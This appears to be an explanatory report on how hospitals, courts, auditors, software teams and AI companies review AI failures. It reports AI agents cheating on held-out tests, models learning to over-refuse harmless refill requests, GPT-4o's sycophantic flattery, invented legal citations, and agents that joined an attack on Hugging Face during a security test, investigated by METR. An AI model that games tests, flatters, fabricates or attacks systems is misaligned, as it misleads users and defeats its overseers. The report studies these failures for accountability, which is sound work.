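Retraining can correct the reported case without fixing the underlying fault. When Chen and colleagues' agents worked towards a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. With several tests, the scoring formula can discourage narrow repairs. Chen and colleagues calculate the share of the possible improvement achieved on each test, then take the geometric mean. If a methotrexate repair achieves 75% of the possible improvement on tablets, 75% on injections and none on patches, the ordinary average is 50%, but the geometric mean is zero because it multiplies the three shares.

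Training a model on the findings can also make it worse at other tasks. Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow instructions, and rejected any method that clearly lowered one of them. Checks like these detect only large losses. If a model gets 80% of 400 questions right, the margin of error is about four points either way, so its score could fall by seven points and the ranges before and after training would still overlap. A hospital should also test the model on the tasks its staff use it for, including those that have never caused a complaint.

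Case reviews collect failures, and in most of the medication failures the safe answer was some form of "stop and check". A model trained only on such cases may learn to give everyone that answer, so half of the 80 requests in the example involve refills that are fine, and a good answer simply approves them. OpenAI also measures how often its models refuse legitimate requests, and Chen and colleagues' agents, when working on larger models, had to discard methods that made the models refuse more harmless requests. A "great call" from a peer learning conference could serve as an example of confident advice that was right.

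Models can also learn to write what the grader rewards. Longer answers have more chances to meet a rubric's positive criteria, so OpenAI adjusts HealthBench scores for length. On the Professional version, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

Style is often the problem with preference pairs. Medical developers commonly use an existing human answer as the better half of each pair and the model's own answer as the worse half. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026), a study of models that interpret medical images, found that models trained on such pairs with DPO learn to favor the style of the human answers, and their clinical accuracy stalls. A method that focused on the medical phrases scored about five points higher on average. A panel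 can get some of the same benefit by editing the AI's bad answer as little as possible, so that the two halves differ only in the dose and the warning.

Test cases can leak into training. HealthBench's conversations and Mui and colleagues' five cases are public, so later models may have seen them. A hospital should keep its regression tests off the web, give the vendor's engineers only the training set, and write new tests from time to time. Rules alone aren't enough. Chen and colleagues' agents had strict rules against using test material, but 39 of their 1,601 attempts still involved cheating. In most of these, the agents resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, but ten involved training data that imitated a test's format. The researchers kept the final test where the agents' computers couldn't reach it.

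Patient privacy needs similar care, because a model can memorise unusual details from its training data and repeat them to a stranger. Removing names may not be enough when the patient has a rare disease and lives in a small town. For most faults, the panel can invent a patient with the same problem, check that the old model still fails on the invented request, and send only that request. The methotrexate error can be handled this way because it doesn't depend on who the woman was.

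### Change control plans

If the AI counts as a medical device in the United States, its manufacturer may need the FDA's authorisation for a significant change. Waiting for it could leave a known fault in use for months. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer describe future changes in its original application and make them later without applying again. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA finalizes guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled device* (2024), and issued the current version in August 2025.

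The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan have three parts: the manufacturer's intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. For an AI that handles refills, the intended change might be further training on errors that hospitals report. The methods would include regression tests, with a pass mark for each, and a check that the AI hasn't started refusing ordinary refills. The impact assessment would cover the risk that correcting the AI's advice on one drug makes its advice on another worse.

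The plan has to describe changes in advance, but case review is most useful for finding faults that nobody expected. A manufacturer can partly address this by describing a procedure for correcting dosing errors without naming every drug. But if a panel found that the AI should also check kidney function before a refill, and the plan didn't cover new kinds of input, the manufacturer would have to consider whether the change needs a separate application. A vendor whose drafting tool isn't a medical device can retrain it without a plan, and a hospital's own regression tests may be the only check on the result.

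## Case review in law, accountancy, software and AI companies

Hospitals have several advantages that make case review possible. Reviewers can often say what good care would have been, the chart records much of what happened, and colleagues make time to meet. The law protects some of what they say, and someone at the hospital can order changes. Lawyers, accountants and programmers also make mistakes with AI, but case review will work for them only if they have these advantages or can find substitutes.

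### Courts and invented citations

Some legal errors are much easier to judge than medical ones. Experts may never agree on whether a death was preventable, but anyone with access to court records can find out in minutes whether a cited case exists. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes how a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

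Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about content invented by AI. With a few exceptions, it includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on such content. The database held 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

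Charlotin's quarterly count has begun to fall, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. The latest drop is probably smaller than it looks. If these figures go by the date of the decision, the database now has 944 cases from before 2026, but it held only 690 in mid-December 2025. Charlotin must have added most of the other 254 later, and he will probably add more from this autumn too.

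He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and thinks the total is modest, "all things considered". If he is right, the courts' sanctions had little to do with the decline. Cases multiplied for more than two years after the Manhattan sanctions were widely reported. But lawyers and litigants were also using AI far more, so the rise doesn't prove that sanctions deterred no one.

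A court reviews these errors in public, names the lawyer and may impose a fine. One advantage over a hospital conference is that the opposing lawyer has every reason to read the brief closely and expose its mistakes. But a contract or letter of advice may never have a hostile reader, and errors in those won't reach the database.

Public punishment also gives lawyers a reason to explain as little as possible. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor in England who cited an invented case and gave an explanation that two High Court judges called "unsatisfactory". The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. A judge can condemn the citation without knowing its source, but anyone trying to prevent similar errors needs to know it, because a ban on chatbots wouldn't stop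 a search engine from showing AI answers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a barrister's list of suspected and confirmed British cases reached 100 in October.

Errors about real cases are harder to catch and easier to disguise. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute over legal fees in which the defendants complained of fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions in the other side's brief. The next day, the lawyer who filed the brief admitted using AI to revise it without checking the citations, and filed a corrected version. The new version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The correction was incomplete in the same way as one that fixes an error about methotrexate but not about other drugs taken weekly.

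Hicks notes that most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. They have no colleagues to hold a conference with, and a professional body can't discipline or train them. The most promising fix for them is probably an automatic check that looks up every citation when someone files a document. It would stop invented cases, whoever filed them, but it wouldn't have caught the false descriptions in Delaware.

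A law firm could review its own errors privately, and legal privilege might protect some of the discussion. Firms have little reason to publish such reviews, so outsiders can't tell how common they are. The responses that do become public are often warnings. Reuters reported in February 2025 that the American firm Morgan & Morgan had told its more than 1,000 lawyers that they could be fired for putting invented information in a court filing. A warning is a weak fix, and this one also gives a junior lawyer a good reason to delete a fake citation found just before the deadline and tell nobody.

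### Audit inspections and a refunded report

Accountants have a compulsory form of case review. After the Enron and WorldCom frauds, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years. Inspectors select individual audits, read the files and question the people who did the work.

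The inspectors' most serious findings concern audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence, whether or not the company's accounts were correct. This standard offers some protection against outcome bias, because inspectors fault a poorly supported opinion even if the company thrives. Auditors must also keep their files for seven years. Reconstructing an AI's answer is much harder if the vendor deletes its logs after 30 days.

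The PCAOB has published the share of inspected audits with at least one of these findings.

| Year of inspection | Audits with a serious deficiency |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% |
| 2021 | 34% |
| 2022 | 40% |
| 2023 | 46% |
| 2024 | 39% |

After nearly two decades of inspections, serious findings were still not rare. But inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the figures don't apply to audits in general. A rise can also reflect worse auditing, tougher inspectors or a different mix of firms. The four largest American firms did better than average, with serious findings in 26% of their inspected audits in 2023 and 20% in 2024.

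*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) provides better evidence than these rates that inspection changes behaviour. It compares foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, using the fact that some countries refused to let American inspectors in. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect gave more warnings that a company might not survive, and reported more weaknesses in companies' internal controls, than auditors it could not inspect. Countries that admitted inspectors may have differed in other ways, but most studies of hospital conferences have no comparison group.

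The law also gives firms an incentive to fix problems. When inspectors criticise a firm's quality controls, the PCAOB can publish that part of the report only if the firm fails to deal with the criticism within 12 months. In 2011 it published such criticisms of Deloitte, the first time it had done so for one of the four largest firms.

Consulting reports have no such inspectors. In 2025 Deloitte Australia refunded the government part of the price, about A$440,000, of a report on the computer system used for welfare penalties. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, had noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in the corrected version that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the department that commissioned the report said its recommendations hadn't changed.

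Rudge recognised that something was wrong because he happened to know the field well. Invented references are also easy to spot, as they are in court. A mistaken analysis with genuine references would have been much harder to detect. Refunding the client doesn't show how the errors got past the firm's own checks.

Audit firms use AI too. In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, the British audit regulator, reported that the six largest firms weren't formally measuring how their automated tools affected audit quality. Inspectors could examine that effect in their existing reviews.

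### The blameless postmortem

Software engineers review failures in a blameless postmortem, a written account of how an incident happened, produced without punishing the people involved. John Allspaw described the practice at the online marketplace Etsy in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012), and Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) made it widely known.

Software teams decide beforehand which incidents require a postmortem, such as any loss of data or an outage longer than a set limit. After such an incident, someone builds a timeline from the system's logs and asks the engineers what they saw, expected and assumed at each point. The team works out the causes and assigns each fix to an owner. Experienced colleagues review the draft postmortem, and the team circulates it so other teams can learn from it.

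GitLab, a company that hosts computer code, published a good example of case review in 2017. An engineer trying to repair a copy of the company's database deleted the live one. GitLab then found that its regular backups had been failing because the backup program was the wrong version for the database. Nobody had noticed, because mail systems had rejected the emails warning of the failures. The company recovered most of the data from a copy an engineer had made for another purpose about six hours earlier. If the review had stopped at the engineer's mistake, GitLab would still have had no working backups.

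Software suits this kind of review better than medicine in some ways. Everyone can agree that a website is down, systems keep logs automatically, and the engineers who find a fault can often fix it the same week. However, whether engineers are protected when they speak candidly depends on their employer's policy, and a court can generally demand the written review.

The evidence that postmortems prevent outages is no better than the evidence for hospital conferences. It consists largely of companies' own accounts and of surveys linking a healthy attitude to failure with better performance. Companies that write careful postmortems probably also test their software carefully, so it is hard to know how much the postmortems contribute.

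### OpenAI reviews its own update

An AI company can apply the same method to a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is about the GPT-4o update that flattered users. The software developer Simon Willison had found the company's first explanation "relatively thin", but he compared this second one to a good outage postmortem (Willison, 2025).

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, so the company changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It published the longer account the following Friday, well before most hospitals would have held their first meeting to review a case.

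OpenAI acknowledges that it released the update over the concerns of some expert testers, who had felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off". Automated tests looked good, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and none of the release checks tested for flattery. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the update's training signals. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so counting their approval is a poor substitute for having experts read the answers.

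The testers may look wiser in hindsight than they did at the time. OpenAI had made several earlier updates to the model but doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about one that turned out to be harmless. Without that number, it is hard to know how many good releases the company would have to delay to stop a bad one.

OpenAI listed six improvements. The strongest is a commitment to block a release over bad behaviour even when the figures look good, because it settles future disagreements in favour of those who object to the behaviour. OpenAI also began adding tests for flattery to its release process. But it named no owners or deadlines for the improvements, so few of them would count as corrective actions in a hospital. The company also chose the review's questions, held all the evidence and judged its own answers.

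### An outside investigation with agreed limits

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be working separately on a security test joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, to investigate. The agents were being tested, not used professionally, but the investigation is one of the most detailed outside reviews of an AI failure so far.

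METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three investigators, one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had asked to add. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They read records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

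OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the attack. The investigators pointed out the limits of this selection, and OpenAI later supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. To check what was still missing, they randomly sampled 100 of the agents' messages and looked for the transcript each came from. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. A hospital panel could use the same check when a vendor says the logs it has provided are complete.

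The investigators couldn't read everything themselves because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). They relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes, once overlooking a large amount of data, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR found no case of the investigating agents lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

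A month earlier, METR had set out what a full investigation would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR got only some of this at OpenAI.

| What METR wanted | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Access to every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model, which OpenAI had withdrawn from use |
| Full transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
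| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| A search for causes in the training data | Outside the agreed questions |
| A judgement on whether the planned fixes would work | Outside the agreed questions |

The investigation could therefore establish much about what happened, but not how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's remedies would stop it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where the report noted an omission.

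METR worried that harsh findings might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and admitted that this had influenced its judgement calls during drafting, though it stands by its conclusions. Doctors who review close colleagues face a similar pressure, and invited investigators can face it even though they work for a different organisation.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Shortly after the investigation, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own inquiry. OpenAI said that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company described a pattern of misconduct but didn't give specifics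 or link the dismissals to METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him in conversation, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information to the press. They write that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material outside the company. Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting and had asked for the access to end. By their account, she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

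Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has a fair point that reviews depend on confidentiality, since a company that can't trust its staff with secrets is unlikely to show outsiders a thousand raw transcripts. But the researchers write that policies for the investigation were still being developed while they worked on it, and a just culture depends on people knowing in advance what isn't allowed. Even if OpenAI is right about every breach, colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell a reviewer nothing.

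Companies could reduce this risk by writing down what staff may share before an investigation starts and having someone outside the chain of command decide whether a breach was an honest mistake. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, includes protocols for discussions with employees and for settling disputes. The programme brings in staff from METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that worked at OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly the limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests of model behaviour.

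OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders the same access as employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers say the company's new safety programme falls far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the programme misses the promise but welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to do it.

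From January 2028, an Illinois law will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million that build the most advanced models to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Such an audit could confirm that a company follows its procedures without examining any failure in depth. The developers will also hire their own auditors, as listed companies did before Enron's collapse, when no public body inspected the auditors' work.

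### What each field has and lacks

| Field | Clear standard of error | Kept record | Peers with time | Protection for candour | Someone able to make the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Yes for invented cases, less so for misread ones | The filing, but often not the AI's log | Opponents and judges | Very little | The lawyer can check citations, but only the vendor can change the model |
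| Audit inspections | Written standards | Files kept for seven years | Full-time inspectors | Some criticism stays private if the firm acts on it | The audit firm |
| Consulting | Varies with the report | Whatever the firm keeps | No regular reviewers | Depends on the firm | The firm |
| Software | Usually | Automatic logs | Yes, where the employer allows it | Company policy | Often the same engineers |
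| AI companies | Clear for a break-in, disputed for tone | Extensive, but under the company's control | Some staff and a few invited outsiders | In doubt at OpenAI | The company |

AI companies have the records and the power to change a model, but they lack settled protection for people who talk to reviewers. Lawyers can identify an invented case with near certainty but can't repair the system that produced it. Audit inspectors come closest to meeting all five conditions, and their arrangement for keeping criticism private could suit AI vendors. A hospital or law firm would report confirmed AI failures to the vendor in confidence. An independent body would publish any that the vendor hadn't fixed within a year, though a year would be far too long for a fault like the daily methotrexate dose.
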